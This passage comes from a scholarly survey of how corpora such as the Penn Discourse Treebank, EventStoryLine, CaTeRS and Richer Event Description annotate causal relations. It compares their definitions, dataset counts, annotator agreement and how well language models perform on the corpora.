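Annotators choose senses from a hierarchy with four classes at the top: Temporal, Comparison, Expansion and Contingency. Prasad and colleagues' manual reserves Contingency for cases in which "one of the situations described in Arg1 and Arg2 causally influences the other". Its main types in version 2 are:

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cause: reason | Arg2 is the cause | "He left because he wasn't feeling well" |
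| Cause: result | Arg2 is the effect | "He wasn't feeling well, so he left" |
| Pragmatic Cause | Arg2 justifies a claim in Arg1 | "He must be ill, because he left early" |
| Condition | Arg2 is a condition for Arg1 | "He will leave if he feels ill" |

The manual gives rough logical definitions in which A < B means that A causes B. "Reason" is Arg2 < Arg1, and "result" is Arg1 < Arg2. In both cases the two situations normally hold, whereas a condition may never come true. For a one-off, "hypothetical" condition, the definition is:

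Arg2 < AF Arg1

Here A means "in every possible future" and F means "at some moment". If the man feels ill, this will cause him to leave at some point, whatever else happens. The definition of a "general" condition is AG(Arg2 < Arg1), where G means "at every moment". It would suit "He leaves whenever he feels ill", because the causal relation always holds. Another subtype, "unreal present", adds that Arg2 is false or unlikely, as in "If he felt ill, he would leave".

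These definitions use the phrase "causally influences" without defining it. They include no counterfactual test and don't distinguish causing from enabling, so annotators have to rely on their own understanding of the phrase. Whether oxygen or only lightning counts as a cause of a forest fire depends on how an annotator reads the sentence describing it.

Prasad, Webber and Lee, in *Discourse Annotation in the PDTB*, describe the changes for version 3. They dropped the subtypes of Condition, some because they were rare and others because annotators found them difficult. As a result, the senses no longer separate counterfactual conditionals from ordinary ones. The researchers also added three kinds of relation:

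- Purpose: someone acts in order to achieve a goal, as in "He left early to see a doctor".
- Negative Condition: something will follow if a situation does not occur, as in "Unless he rests, he will get worse".
- Negative Result: Arg1 explains why Arg2 does not happen. The corpus example is a forest clearing "much too small to have allowed a conventional landing".

In version 2, annotators labelled purposes introduced by "so that" as "result", which made the action the cause and the goal its effect. BECauSE treats the goal as the cause and the action as the effect. Version 3 uses a "purpose" label, which records which argument is the goal but not which is the cause.

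### When "because" introduces evidence

The PDTB covers sentences in which "because" introduces evidence, such as "She must have met him before, because she recognized him yesterday", which BECauSE 2.0 leaves out. An annotator would mark "she recognized him yesterday" as Arg2, since "because" belongs to that clause, and "She must have met him before" as Arg1. Labelling the relation as an ordinary "reason" would imply that recognizing him caused the earlier meeting. In version 2 the annotator can choose Pragmatic Cause instead. The manual's example is the claim "Mrs Yeargin is lying", followed by a report that earlier students had described similar help from her. The students' accounts support the claim but did not cause her to lie.

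In version 3, the annotator would label the sentence about the meeting as "reason" and add a "belief" feature to Arg1. The feature indicates that the recognition is the speaker's reason for believing that the earlier meeting happened.

A similar feature, for speech acts, applies when the second clause explains why someone said or asked something. One person in the corpus asks which sector is "stepping forward to pick up the slack" and adds "I draw a blank". The person asks because they don't know the answer.

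Replacing Pragmatic Cause with a belief feature also changes what the label means. According to the version 2 manual, in Pragmatic Cause "there is no causal influence between the two situations", which seems inconsistent with the definition of the Contingency class that contains it. Version 3 resolves this by treating the evidence as a cause of the speaker's belief. This analysis is sensible, but if researchers merge "reason" with "reason plus belief" and then ask whether the recognition caused the meeting, the answer key will wrongly list "yes".

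*Multi-Lingual Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition with Multi-Label Hierarchical Learning* (2025) reports that the annotators of DiscoGeM 2.0, a later corpus that draws on these senses, did not label the belief and speech-act senses. A model trained only on that corpus therefore has no labels that distinguish a cause from a piece of evidence.

### How much of the corpus is causal

Version 2 contains 40,600 labelled relations, including EntRel and NoRel. Prasad and colleagues count 3,741 explicit and 4,255 implicit relations in the Contingency class. Contingency relations make up 20% of the explicit relations and 26% of the implicit ones. In total, there are about 25 times as many of them as there are causal links in Causal-TimeBank, which has 318.

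Dunietz and colleagues' lower figure for explicit relations, just over 12%, probably excludes conditionals, which writers usually mark with "if". Causation is more common among unmarked relations whether or not conditionals are counted, but counting them makes the gap much smaller.

*Penn Discourse Treebank Version 3.0* (Prasad, Webber and colleagues, 2019) adds 13,000 relations, bringing the total to over 53,000. More than 7,000 relations now have the sense Cause. Nearly all the new relations are within single sentences, and about 5,800 of them involve joined verb phrases. *A Discourse-Annotated Corpus of Conjoined VPs* (Webber, Prasad and colleagues, 2016) gives the example "Scopes was convicted and fined $100", in which the fine is a consequence of the conviction. Version 3 lets annotators label "and" as a simple conjunction and record the implied result separately.

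Annotators can also give one connective two senses. They labelled 50 uses of "after" and 107 of "when" as both causal and temporal, whereas the Causal-TimeBank guidelines treat these words as temporal only. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *Sample annotation of explicit relations* labels "since" as both a reason and a time in a passage where a speaker recalls no disorder in currency markets "since the 1974 guidelines were adopted".

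The number of double labels depends partly on how the options are presented. In an early experiment, two annotators could choose "temporal", "causal" or "temporal/causal" for 100 uses of "when". One chose the combined label 22 times and the other 28 times. In the finished corpus, where annotators had to think of adding a second sense themselves, only 18.6% of the uses of "when" are labeled both temporal and causal, even with conditionals counted as causal. Prasad and colleagues conclude that annotators probably overlooked some double meanings.

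Two annotators labeled the sense of each relation. If they disagreed about the class, such as Contingency or Expansion, a team of experts decided. If they agreed on the class but not on a finer sense, the relation automatically received the more general label. This left 701 relations with only a class label, almost all of them in Comparison or Expansion. Annotators therefore seem to have had little trouble telling Cause from Condition once they agreed that a relation was contingent. The figure does not show how often they disagreed about whether a relation was contingent.

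Annotators may have found it harder to agree because they labelled explicit relations one connective at a time across the whole corpus, rather than reading each article from start to finish. A later study of Hindi annotation compared this method with two others and found better agreement when annotators worked through one text at a time.

### What the insertion test measures

The designers wanted reliable labels without training annotators to reason about abstract relations. Most readers can tell whether "because" or "for example" fits between two sentences, even if they have no theory of causation. The test also records the annotator's interpretation so that others can check it. Without such a test, the treebank would probably have left out thousands of implicit causal relations, as Causal-TimeBank did.

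But the test measures whether a connective would read well, and one can read well even when the first event didn't cause the second. For example, "so" fits naturally between "The barometer is falling" and "A storm is coming", although barometers do not cause storms. The annotator has to notice this difference when choosing the sense.

The opposite problem arises in Chinese. Nianwen Xue and Yuping Zhou, who built a Chinese discourse treebank, found that a connective often does not fit the wording even when it expresses the relation exactly. A connective can therefore be unacceptable for stylistic reasons unrelated to causation. Xue and Zhou had annotators paraphrase the relation instead of inserting a connective.

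People also agree on some insertions more than others. Prasad and colleagues describe a pilot study in which online workers chose a conjunction to put before an adverb. For "He suspected he shouldn't say that. Instead he lied.", 49 of 52 workers inserted "so". For a passage about a woman who laughed when someone expected her to be upset, only 33 of 52 inserted "because". The other 19 chose something else, so an answer key with a single connective would mark a common reading as wrong.

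One task in *DiscoTrack* (2025) gives this test to language models. The model sees two consecutive stretches of text and predicts the missing connective, or answers that none fits. A correct "because" shows that the model can predict how an annotator would join the two, but it does not show whether the model took the second as a cause or as evidence.

### Language models and implicit relations

Researchers often test implicit relation recognition with only the four top-level classes. *Improving Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition with Natural Language Explanations from LLMs* (2026) does this, with 12,775 relations for training and 1,046 for testing. A model that answers "Contingency" is marked correct even if it mistakes the cause for the effect. The same answer is marked correct for Mrs Yeargin's case, in which neither situation causes the other.

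About 55% of implicit relations in version 2 have an Expansion sense, so a model that always answered "Expansion" would be right more than half the time without finding any causes. Researchers therefore report macro-averaged F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four classes, as well as accuracy. Scores from different studies may not be comparable, because many researchers test on sections 21 and 22 of the corpus while the manual recommends section 23.

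*BeDiscovER* (Li and Carenini, 2025) tested models on a finer set of 17 relations, using corpora annotated in several styles. On the PDTB-style corpora, GPT-5-mini with high reasoning effort scored 47.4% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 43.7%. The best system trained specifically for the task scored 79.0% with fewer than 4 billion parameters. Much stronger general models have appeared since. The scores combine explicit and implicit relations of every sense, so they do not show how well the models recognised implicit causes.

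Li and Carenini interpret the low scores as a sign that language models lack robust internal representations of discourse relations. The trained systems may also have scored higher because they learned the annotators' conventions from thousands of examples, while the general models had to work from a prompt. For instance, causal reasoning alone would not reveal whether the annotators count a purpose as a result. The size of the gap supports this explanation, since a small trained system is unlikely to understand causation better than a much larger general model.

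Explicit connectives seem to make the task easier. All the models in the study did much better on Thai than on Nigerian Pidgin, and Li and Carenini suggest that this is because the Thai corpus has many explicit connectives and the Nigerian Pidgin corpus has few.

*For What Reason?* (Bhattacharyya and Wein, 2026) examines how two small models process a connective. The models had to choose "able" or "unable" to complete sentences such as "John studied hard, so he was ___ to pass the exam", and contrasting sentences in which "yet" replaced "so". Without worked examples, Llama 3 reached an F1 of 0.96 and Mistral 0.80. The researchers then replaced a model's internal activity at "so" with its activity at "yet". This switched the model's answer when done in some early and middle layers but not in later ones, which suggests that the models had already used the connective by then.

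That is reasonable, since "so" and "yet" change the meaning. The task also required the everyday knowledge that studying helps people pass exams and that breaking rules can keep them off a team. But "John studied hard. He passed the exam." has no connective, so a model has to infer the relation from that knowledge alone. Good results with "so" and "yet" are therefore weak evidence of how the same models would handle implicit causes.

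## Causation as explanation in a news story: EventStoryLine

EventStoryLine is a corpus of news articles about disasters, shootings, accidents and trials, in which annotators linked events that explain one another. Tommaso Caselli and Piek Vossen of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam released it in 2017 to help researchers build systems that reconstruct the plot of a news story. The annotated relation is deliberately broader than causation. *A Survey of Event Causality Identification* nevertheless lists EventStoryLine and Causal-TimeBank as the two most widely used tests of event causality identification. Researchers who use EventStoryLine for this purpose usually count every link as causal.

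### What a plot link records

Caselli and Vossen (2016) first proposed the scheme in *The Storyline Annotation and Representation Scheme (StaR)*. They borrowed the idea from narrative theory that a story builds through rising action to a climax and then resolves through falling action. Annotators draw a "plot link" between two events and label it as rising or falling action. In one article, police officers shot and killed a 16-year-old because he allegedly pointed a gun at them. The link from "pointed" to "shot" is a rising action, because the pointing led up to the shooting. The link from "shot" to "killed" is a falling action, because the death was the outcome. Annotators do not mark the climax, which should turn out to be the event with the most rising-action links leading to it and falling-action links leading away from it.

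In the released corpus, a plot link joins two event mentions when one "explains/justifies the occurrence of the other", as Caselli and Vossen (2017), in *The Event StoryLine Corpus*, put it. Annotators ask why something happened and look for the answer among the other events in the article. The link covers causing, enabling and preventing, and also four relations that Caselli and Vossen name without defining. The examples here are illustrations, not taken from the corpus:

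| Relation | Example |
|---|---|
| Contingency | Troops will withdraw if the talks succeed |
| Sub-event | A gunshot is part of a massacre |
| Entailment | A conviction implies that there was a trial |
| Co-participation | The same man escapes from prison and steals a car |

Some of these pairs are not causal in any ordinary sense. For example, a conviction does not cause the trial that came before it. The annotation does not record which relation holds, so a sub-event link looks the same as a causal one.

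Annotators could link only events that describe a situation, such as an occurrence, a state or a perception. They left out reporting verbs, such as "said", and words like "began". They recorded causative verbs as signals rather than events. In a sentence about a quake "sparking a tsunami", the link runs from "quake" to "tsunami", with "sparking" as its signal and an extra attribute marking the causation as explicit.

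### Four links in one sentence

Caselli and Vossen illustrate the scheme with "The earthquake killed 14 and left hundred trapped in collapsed buildings." It has four links, all rising actions:

- earthquake → killed
- earthquake → collapsed
- earthquake → trapped
- collapsed → trapped

None of them has the attribute for explicit causation in the printed example, although "left" arguably makes explicit that the earthquake trapped people. The deaths here are the target of a rising action, while the death in the police shooting was the target of a falling action, so the label seems to depend on how an annotator sees the structure of the story as well as on what caused what.

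Plot links are asymmetric. The collapse explains why people were trapped, but not the other way around. The links are also non-transitive, so links from A to B and from B to C do not imply a link from A to C. Annotators linked "earthquake" to "trapped" because the earthquake is itself a good explanation of why people were trapped, not because the collapse connects the two.

This rule exists because explanations can weaken along a chain. Suppose a robbery leads to a car chase, the chase to a crash, and the crash to a road closure. The crash explains the closure, but few people would say the road was closed because of a robbery. On Lewis's account, the chain would still make the robbery a cause of the closure.

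*EventFull* (2024), a study of event annotation, keeps this rule and does not infer any links from chains. Liu, Xiang and Wang (2024) instead argue in *Identifying while Learning for Document Event Causality Identification* that once a system has identified that a shooting led to a killing and the killing to an arrest, those links help it identify a causal relation between the shooting and the arrest. The annotators did not infer links this way, though it may be a useful heuristic.

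### From 2,265 links to 5,519

The first version, 0.9, covers 22 topics in 258 documents. Caselli and Vossen took the articles from an existing corpus, ECB+, in which annotators had marked event mentions and linked those that refer to the same event. Two experts annotated 2,265 plot links, of which 1,147 are rising actions and 1,118 are falling actions. They marked only 117 of the links (about 5%) as explicit causal relations.

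A program then copied each link to every other mention of the same events in the article. If an article mentions an earthquake three times and the deaths twice, one link between them becomes six. This raised the total to 5,519 links.

Copying increased both the number of links and the share that cross sentences. Caselli and Inel (2018) report in *Crowdsourcing StoryLines* that 1,571 of the 2,290 expert links in version 1.0, or 69%, join events in the same sentence. Gao, Choubey and Huang (2019), in *Modeling Document-level Causal Structures for Event Causal Relation Identification*, use the slightly smaller version 0.9 and count 1,770 links within sentences (31%) and 3,855 across them after copying. Most of the cross-sentence links are therefore copies, and no annotator judged those pairs of mentions directly.

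The copied links are valid if the earlier annotators correctly identified which mentions refer to the same event. But Liu and colleagues found pairs of mentions that the corpus marks both as the same event and as cause and effect. They also found causal loops in 16 documents, where following the links leads from an event back to itself. They suspect that copying introduced some of the false links. After they removed the conflicting pairs, six documents still had loops, which three researchers corrected by hand.

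### Agreement and the link-everything baseline

Caselli and Vossen measured agreement between two annotators on four topics, after a training phase in which the annotators compared their work and the guidelines became more specific. The average Dice coefficient was 0.638, so one trained expert scored against the other would get an F1 of about 0.64. Agreement was highest for a shooting, at 0.723, and lowest for a prison escape, at 0.48. Caselli and Vossen suggest that some kinds of event produce more linear stories than others. A shooting has an obvious central event, whereas an escape may involve hostages, a chase and several crimes that annotators could reasonably connect in many ways.

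One baseline linked every eligible pair of events. On 16 topics, its recall was 0.988 but its precision was only 0.156, so about five in six eligible pairs have no plot link. Two events can appear in the same report of a disaster without either explaining the other, for example when a journalist mentions an older earthquake for comparison. Two other baselines chose pairs of words that often occur together. Their precision was 0.137 and 0.227, and they found fewer than a fifth of the links.

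The missing links are less reliable than these figures suggest. Annotators were free to choose which pairs to link, because checking every pair would have taken too long. They may have rejected an unlinked pair or never considered it.

### How plot links became causal labels

The corpus's creators started the renaming. In the subtitle of their 2017 paper, they call the corpus a benchmark for "causal and temporal relation extraction", although in the text they put "causal" in quotation marks when describing plot links. A year later, Caselli and Inel wrote that they used "causal relations" and "plot-like relations" as synonyms, both meaning contingency in a broad sense.

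In 2019, Gao and colleagues treated every plot link in the corpus as a causal link, and described the corpus as the largest dataset for identifying causal relations. They wrote that 117 links have explicit causal cues "while the others are implicit". A link based on a sub-event or a shared participant therefore counts as implicit causation. They also ignored the direction of the links and asked only whether two events were causally related. Several later studies, including *DAPrompt* and *ERGO*, split the topics into training and test data the same way.

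In *Predicting Directionality in Causal Relations in Text*, Hosseini, Broniatowski and Diab (2021) state that causality in EventStoryLine means contingency rather than strict causation, but they still convert both types of plot link into cause-effect pairs. They exclude the Penn Discourse Treebank's Negative Result relations, reasoning that preventing something is not causing it. Plot links also cover prevention, but those cases can't be filtered out by label.

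*UniCausal* (Tan, Zuo and Ng, 2022), a collection of six datasets, uses the corpus to label whole sentences and counts 1,043 of 2,000 training sentences as causal. Webis' *EventStoryLine (ESL)*, a recent conversion for a causality benchmark, also treats negated events like any others, so a collapse that did not happen can be an event in a causal test.

In the 2016 example, rising-action and falling-action links both run from the earlier event to its result. Liu and colleagues convert rising actions to "cause" and falling actions to "effect", which makes them point in opposite directions. If the released files follow the 2016 example, this conversion swaps cause and effect in every falling-action link.

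The survey defines causation broadly, but its definition does not cover two events that merely share a participant, so it does not justify the renaming. The definition includes enabling, preventing, counterfactual dependence, and cases in which one event logically implies another. By the last criterion, a conviction would cause the trial, because a conviction implies that there was a trial.

One of the survey's examples shows that an explanatory link can differ from a causal one. A warship foiled a pirate attack while escorting merchant vessels, and the survey lists "foiled" as the cause of "escorting". The escort helps explain how the ship came to foil the attack, so a plot link between the two would make sense. But foiling the attack did not cause the escort, which was already under way.

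### Why the published counts differ

Papers give several sizes for EventStoryLine, mainly because they use different versions or count different subsets:

| Count | Version | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 2,265 | 0.9 | Links drawn by the experts |
| 5,519 | 0.9 | All links after copying, as first published |
| 5,625 | 0.9 | All links after copying, in a later release |
| 1,770 | 0.9 | The links among the 5,625 that are within one sentence |
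| 2,290 | 1.0 | Links drawn by the experts, in 281 articles |
| 5,684 | 1.0 | All links after copying |

*The Causal News Corpus* gives the size of EventStoryLine as 1,770 links, which leaves out more than two-thirds of them. DAPrompt gives a total of 5,655, but its subtotals add up to 5,625. ERGO lists 3,885 cross-sentence links instead of 3,855, and the higher number would produce the total of 5,655, so the extra 30 links are probably a typing error. The survey lists 5,655 "relations" and 5,519 causal ones, which implies that 136 links are not causal, but both figures appear to be counts of the same plot links.

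The number of pairs without links varies more. Gao and colleagues count 46,521 cross-sentence pairs and ERGO counts 62,774, so causal pairs make up 8% of the first total and 6% of the second. Both count 7,805 pairs within sentences, of which 23% are causal. Before counting, Gao and colleagues removed 639 mentions of reporting, causative, aspectual and perception events, even though the original scheme allows links to perceptions.

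In Gao and colleagues' test, labeling every pair "causal" gave an F1 of 0.37 for pairs within a sentence and 0.16 for pairs across sentences, compared with 0.08 on the smaller set of Causal-TimeBank pairs.

How researchers divide the articles between training and testing also matters. *Semantic Structure Enhanced Event Causality Identification* (2023) describes two methods. One keeps whole topics for testing, while the other divides documents at random, so that a model trains on articles about every topic. A model tested on an article about an earthquake may then have already seen another report of the same earthquake and its consequences.

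### The crowd-annotated versions

Caselli and Inel asked online workers to annotate 1,204 sentences containing 7,778 event pairs. Fifteen workers judged each item, choosing from statements such as "bombs causes war" and "bombs is caused by war". They received no definition of causation and no examples, because the researchers wanted a range of interpretations. Each proposed link got a score from 0 to 1, based on how many workers chose it and how often those workers agreed with others.

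The crowd and the experts disagreed mostly about which events to link. At a threshold of 0.6, the crowd produced 1,540 links, the same number as the experts had drawn in these sentences, but only 42% of them matched the experts' links in both pair and direction. When both groups linked a pair, they agreed on its direction more than 90% of the time.

Caselli and Inel then checked a fifth of the crowd's additional pairs by hand. They judged 63% valid at a threshold of 0.7 and about half valid at 0.5. If the unchecked pairs at 0.5 are similar, the experts missed roughly 700 valid pairs, nearly half as many as they had marked. As with Causal-TimeBank, some apparent over-attribution may therefore be correct.

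Crowd workers also made mistakes. In an article about an earthquake in a region that a tsunami had devastated in 2004, they linked the new deaths to the earlier quake. In another article, a prison escapee took officers hostage, made them drive to a town and then restrained them. Workers linked the driving to the officers' restraint, although the hostage-taking is a better explanation for it.

The download page, *Event StoryLine Corpus*, offers the crowd workers' links as version 1.2, which covers only pairs within the same sentence. Version 1.5 combines them with the experts' links and records the source of each. The experts looked for explanations, while the workers saw the word "causes", so researchers who use version 1.5 without separating the two sources mix two slightly different meanings of a link.

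### What the broad relation gains and loses

Plot links capture much of what readers understand from a news story but marker-based schemes leave out. About 95% of the expert links lack the attribute for explicit causation, and annotators could connect events anywhere in an article, not just in neighbouring sentences. This coverage is useful for a system that summarises a disaster or answers questions about why people died, and it may not matter there whether an explanation is strictly causal.

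In a test of causal reasoning, a model that correctly denies that a gunshot caused the massacre it was part of would lose marks if the annotators had linked the two. Another model could gain marks by answering "causal" whenever two events seem to belong to the same story. Researchers cannot filter out the non-causal links, because only the 117 explicit links have an attribute that identifies them as causal. Someone would have to annotate the others again to find out how many are causal.

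## Causation as what would follow in context: CaTeRS, Richer Event Description and MAVEN-ERE

In the corpora CaTeRS, Richer Event Description and MAVEN-ERE, annotators judge whether, in the situation a text describes, one event was enough to bring about another, or whether the second could not have happened without the first. EventStoryLine's plot links cover both cases without recording which one applies. CaTeRS (the Causal and Temporal Relation Scheme; Mostafazadeh and colleagues, 2016) uses short everyday stories. *Richer Event Description* (O'Gorman, Wright-Bettner and Palmer, 2016) draws a similar distinction in news reports and forum posts, and *MAVEN-ERE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) extends it to thousands of Wikipedia articles.

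### The three CaTeRS definitions

Mostafazadeh and colleagues wanted to help programs learn scripts, the usual sequences of events in familiar situations, such as entering a restaurant, sitting down and asking for the menu. They used ROCStories, a collection of 40,000 five-sentence stories about everyday life. They kept Wolff's three types of causation but defined them by commonsense contingency instead of forces:

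| Label | Definition | As a probability | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A causes B | "If A occurs, B most probably occurs as a result" | P(B given A and S) is high | "Harry fell and skinned his knee" |
| A enables B | "If A does not occur, B most probably does not occur" | P(B given not-A and S) is low | "Karla earned more money and finally bought a house" |
| A prevents B | "If A occurs, B most probably does not occur as a result" | P(B given A and S) is low | "It was raining so hard that it prevented me from going to the school" |

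S is the situation in the story, or "the context" in the definitions. The probabilities are a translation of those definitions, and the annotators did not estimate any numbers.

The first definition tests whether A was sufficient for B in the circumstances, and the second tests whether A was necessary. Cheng and Novick's ΔP is the probability of B with A minus the probability of B without A, whereas each CaTeRS label depends on only one of these probabilities. Suppose Karla had a 20% chance of buying a house if she got the extra money and a 1% chance if she didn't. By the CaTeRS definitions, the money enabled the purchase, because 1% is low, but did not cause it, because 20% is not high.

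The definitions draw on a psychological theory from *Causal reasoning with mental models* (Khemlani, Barbey and Johnson-Laird, 2014), which holds that people understand a causal claim as a list of possibilities. "Runoff causes contamination" rules out runoff without contamination, though contamination may also have other sources. "Runoff allows contamination" means only that contamination is possible given runoff. Listeners usually also infer that contamination needs runoff, but Khemlani and colleagues do not count this as part of the core meaning.

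CaTeRS turns that inference into the definition of enabling. It also adds "most probably" to a theory whose creators regard it as deterministic. Khemlani and colleagues object to probabilistic accounts partly because causes and enabling conditions both raise the probability of an effect, which makes them hard to tell apart. CaTeRS avoids this problem by using a different probability for each label.

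### Four hard cases

The example about Harry does not easily fit the definition, which does not specify how much of the story annotators should treat as given. If they know only that Harry fell, "enables" describes the relation better than "causes", because most falls do not skin a knee. If they imagine that he was running on gravel in shorts, a skinned knee becomes likely. If they treat the whole story as given, including the injury, the injury has a probability of 1 whatever else happened.

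Sometimes a writer's wording shows which factor is the cause and which is the enabling condition. In one of Khemlani and colleagues' examples, given good sunlight, a fertilizer makes poor flowers grow well, but without good sunlight they do not grow well even with the fertilizer. Here the fertilizer is the cause and the sunlight enables it. A second version begins "Given the use of a certain new fertilizer", and the two swap roles. Five-sentence stories rarely state the background this explicitly, so annotators have to supply it.

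A trivial antecedent can also pass the test for enabling. Harry would not have skinned his knee if he had never been born, so his birth counts as enabling the injury. Few stories mention a character's birth, but RED's annotators had the same problem with the word "remarriage". A remarriage requires an earlier marriage by definition, but many people would hesitate to call the earlier marriage a precondition of it. O'Gorman and colleagues examined 60 relations that annotators had marked and adjudicators had discarded, and 12 of them involved such presuppositions.

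Another difficulty arises when the effect was likely anyway. If Tom feeds his cat at night, the sun will almost certainly rise the next morning, and only the words "as a result" prevent a causal label. An annotator must already recognise causation to apply those words, so probability is only part of the definition. The definition of enabling omits "as a result" but adds in brackets that B is "not enabled to occur", which is circular. Without that addition, a falling barometer could count as enabling a storm, because storms are unlikely when the barometer does not fall.

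CaTeRS handles an effect with two sufficient causes better. *Challenges of Adding Causation to Richer Event Descriptions* (Ikuta, Styler and colleagues, 2014) describes two people who shoot a third at the same moment, one in the head and one in the heart. An autopsy shows that either shot alone would have killed the victim. Under the CaTeRS definitions both shots caused the death, since death was highly likely given either one, whereas a simple counterfactual test would count neither as a cause. Neither shot enabled the death under those definitions, because the other would have killed the victim anyway.

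Many events are both sufficient and necessary for a later event. In one CaTeRS story, someone cracks a joke and embarrassment follows. Annotators marked the joke as causing the embarrassment, but the joke might also have been necessary for it. Annotators can choose only one relation for each pair, and the published scheme has no rule for choosing between "causes" and "enables" when both fit. Researchers therefore cannot use a "causes" label to check a model's answer about what would have happened without the cause.

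### Thirteen relations in a five-sentence story

Annotators choose from nine causal relations and four temporal ones. The causal relations combine a type with the timing of the two events:

| Type | Possible timing |
|---|---|
| Cause | before, overlaps |
| Enable | before, overlaps |
| Prevent | before, overlaps |
| Cause-to-end | before, overlaps, during |
| No causal relation | before, overlaps, contains, identity |

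A cause has to start before its effect but can continue during it. In "The fire burned down the house", the fire was still going when the house began to burn down, so the relation is "cause (overlaps)". The "cause-to-end" relation covers sentences such as "The famine ended the war", in which one event stops another.

For each pair, annotators first decide whether there is a causal relation and use a purely temporal label only if they find none. A "before" label therefore means the annotator considered the pair and saw only a sequence. This is better evidence against causation than an unlinked pair in Causal-TimeBank, where annotators did not record such decisions. But CaTeRS also has unlinked pairs, because annotators mark as few relations as they need. If event A comes before B and B comes before C, they can leave out the link between A and C.

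The events can be in any of the five sentences. Mostafazadeh and colleagues told annotators to look for the "intuitive commonsensical relation" throughout the story, whether or not a marker expresses it. Verbs such as "cause" and "prevent" usually signal a relation and are not events. In "The explosion caused him to die", the causal link is from "explosion" to "die". Unlike in BECauSE, a person cannot be a cause.

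The 320 annotated stories contain 2,708 events and 2,715 relations, of which 488 (18%) are causal. The most common causal relation is "cause (before)". The stories have 18 causal links per 100 events, compared with about 5 in Causal-TimeBank. The rate is higher partly because annotators could infer unmarked causation, and partly because ROCStories excludes anything irrelevant to the main story, so its events are more closely connected than those in a news article.

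Mostafazadeh and colleagues found that the order in which these stories mention events differed from the order in which the events happened only 23% of the time. A model that always took the earlier-mentioned event as the cause might therefore get most causal directions right, although the figure covers temporal relations as well as causal ones.

Researchers may have trouble testing models on CaTeRS. Wang and colleagues reported in 2022 that the original data was unavailable. Cui and colleagues list 2,502 relations, 308 of them causal, and both figures are lower than those in the original paper.

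### Agreement about a judgement of likelihood

Four experts annotated the same 20 stories. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.91 on which words name events, but only 0.49 on the relations between events. The second figure rose to 0.51 after Mostafazadeh and colleagues added relations that follow logically from others. A comparable task on temporal relations in clinical notes had kappas of 0.44 and 0.47.

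Two annotators can understand a story in the same way and still disagree about a CaTeRS relation, without either being mistaken. Suppose both think there was a 70% chance that the joke would embarrass someone. One may consider this "most probably" and the other may not, since the definition has no threshold. Annotators may also estimate the chance differently because they know different people or imagine different details.

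An answer key reduces such judgements to a single label. A model that also puts the chance at 70% but answers "no" would be marked wrong only because it uses a different threshold. Researchers could compare the model's estimate with the whole range if they recorded probabilities from several people, but none of the three corpora includes such probabilities. Resolving disagreements through discussion, as Mostafazadeh and colleagues planned to do, would make the labels more consistent, but the threshold would be just as arbitrary.

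However, likelihood judgements may not be the main reason for the moderate agreement. The kappa also covers temporal relations, which make up more than four in five relations in the corpus. The researchers also counted a disagreement when one annotator left out a relation that another marked, and the first annotator may simply have missed it.

For *MECI*, Lai, Pouran Ben Veyseh and colleagues (2022) had annotators use EventStoryLine's guidelines to mark explicit and implicit causation in five-sentence Wikipedia passages. The kappa for causal relations ranged from 0.58 in Danish to 0.80 in English, so people can agree fairly well on causation that the text doesn't mark explicitly. But each language had only two annotators, so the range may reflect differences between the pairs of annotators as much as differences between the texts.

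### How RED separated causes from preconditions

RED's designers began with a purely counterfactual definition: X caused Y if Y would not have occurred without X. Ikuta and colleagues describe how three experienced annotators applied it to texts modelled on intelligence reports. According to one sentence, North Korea would allow full inspections only after much of a project defined in a 1994 accord was completed. One annotator marked "allow" as the cause of "inspections" and "defined" as the cause of "project", while another marked no causal relations in the sentence.

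The first annotator had followed the guidelines, because there would have been no inspections without permission and no project without a definition. But Ikuta and colleagues felt that the permission and the definition were not causes. The guidelines' definition of causation also allowed so many links that it confused annotators, and the team stopped the work.

Their new guidelines use two labels, and annotators apply both "according to the writer", reporting the writer's view instead of their own. They choose CAUSES if event Y was "inevitable" once event X had happened, which is a stronger condition than CaTeRS's "most probably". They choose PRECONDITIONS if Y would not have happened without X, which was the old definition of a cause.

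Ikuta and colleagues illustrate the writer's role with the example of a prehistoric wildfire. If a text says that oxygen in the atmosphere "accompanied by a lightning strike" triggered the fire, annotators mark both as causes. If the text attributes the fire to lightning and mentions the oxygen only as a feature of the period, they mark only the lightning. This matches how people talk, but it fits the definition only loosely, because the first text implies that oxygen and lightning together made the fire inevitable and that neither would have been enough alone.

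How a writer divides up an event also affects the label. In the lecture slides *Representing Complex Meaning*, Styler, a member of the RED team, compares "The rockfall destroyed the overfull dam" with "The over-filling destroyed the rockfall-damaged dam". Both sentences contain the same two conditions, but the writer presents a different one as decisive in each. Styler also breaks the shooting of a T-Rex into smaller and smaller steps, from the shot to the trigger, the hammer and the firing pin. In a short sentence, pulling the trigger may seem to make the death inevitable, but a longer one shows several points at which the gun could have failed.

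Ikuta and colleagues justify dropping the counterfactual definition of a cause by citing experiments by the psychologist Peter White. In one, participants read how the populations of five species changed over five seasons and had to work out which species preyed on which. They were told to rely on counterfactual dependence, but only 5 of 36 got both sets of answers right. Many relied on the order of the changes instead. This is limited evidence about annotation, because the participants inferred relations from patterns of change rather than from a writer's account. The new scheme also still requires counterfactual judgements for every precondition, and preconditions make up more than half of its causal relations.

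The released corpus has 95 documents and 1,147 causal relations. O'Gorman and colleagues added paraphrase tests and rules for difficult cases, and combined each causal label with "before" or "overlap". When one event prevents another, they treat the first as a cause or precondition of an event that did not happen.

One annotated sentence reports that the removal of Egypt's president Mohamed Morsi "enraged" members of the Muslim Brotherhood and "led to" attacks by extremists. The annotation labels the removal a cause of the anger but only a precondition of the attacks. "Led to" is a causal marker, so Causal-TimeBank's guidelines would also support a causal link between the removal and the attacks. RED's label is more precise, since the removal did not make violence inevitable. RED's guidelines let annotators infer causation without a connective or causal verb, although Lai and colleagues list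 the dataset as containing only explicit relations.

### Low agreement in RED

In a pilot on ten reports, two annotators produced 114 causal labels, and 42 of these matched ignoring differences in timing and certainty, giving an F1 of 0.37. Most of the disagreements arose because the annotators had identified events separately at an earlier stage. For example, in a sentence about a budget for a border barrier, one had marked "budget" as an event and the other "allocated". Ikuta and colleagues judged that 41 disagreements would disappear if someone first settled which words were events. Their main F1 of 0.58 is an estimate that excludes these disagreements.

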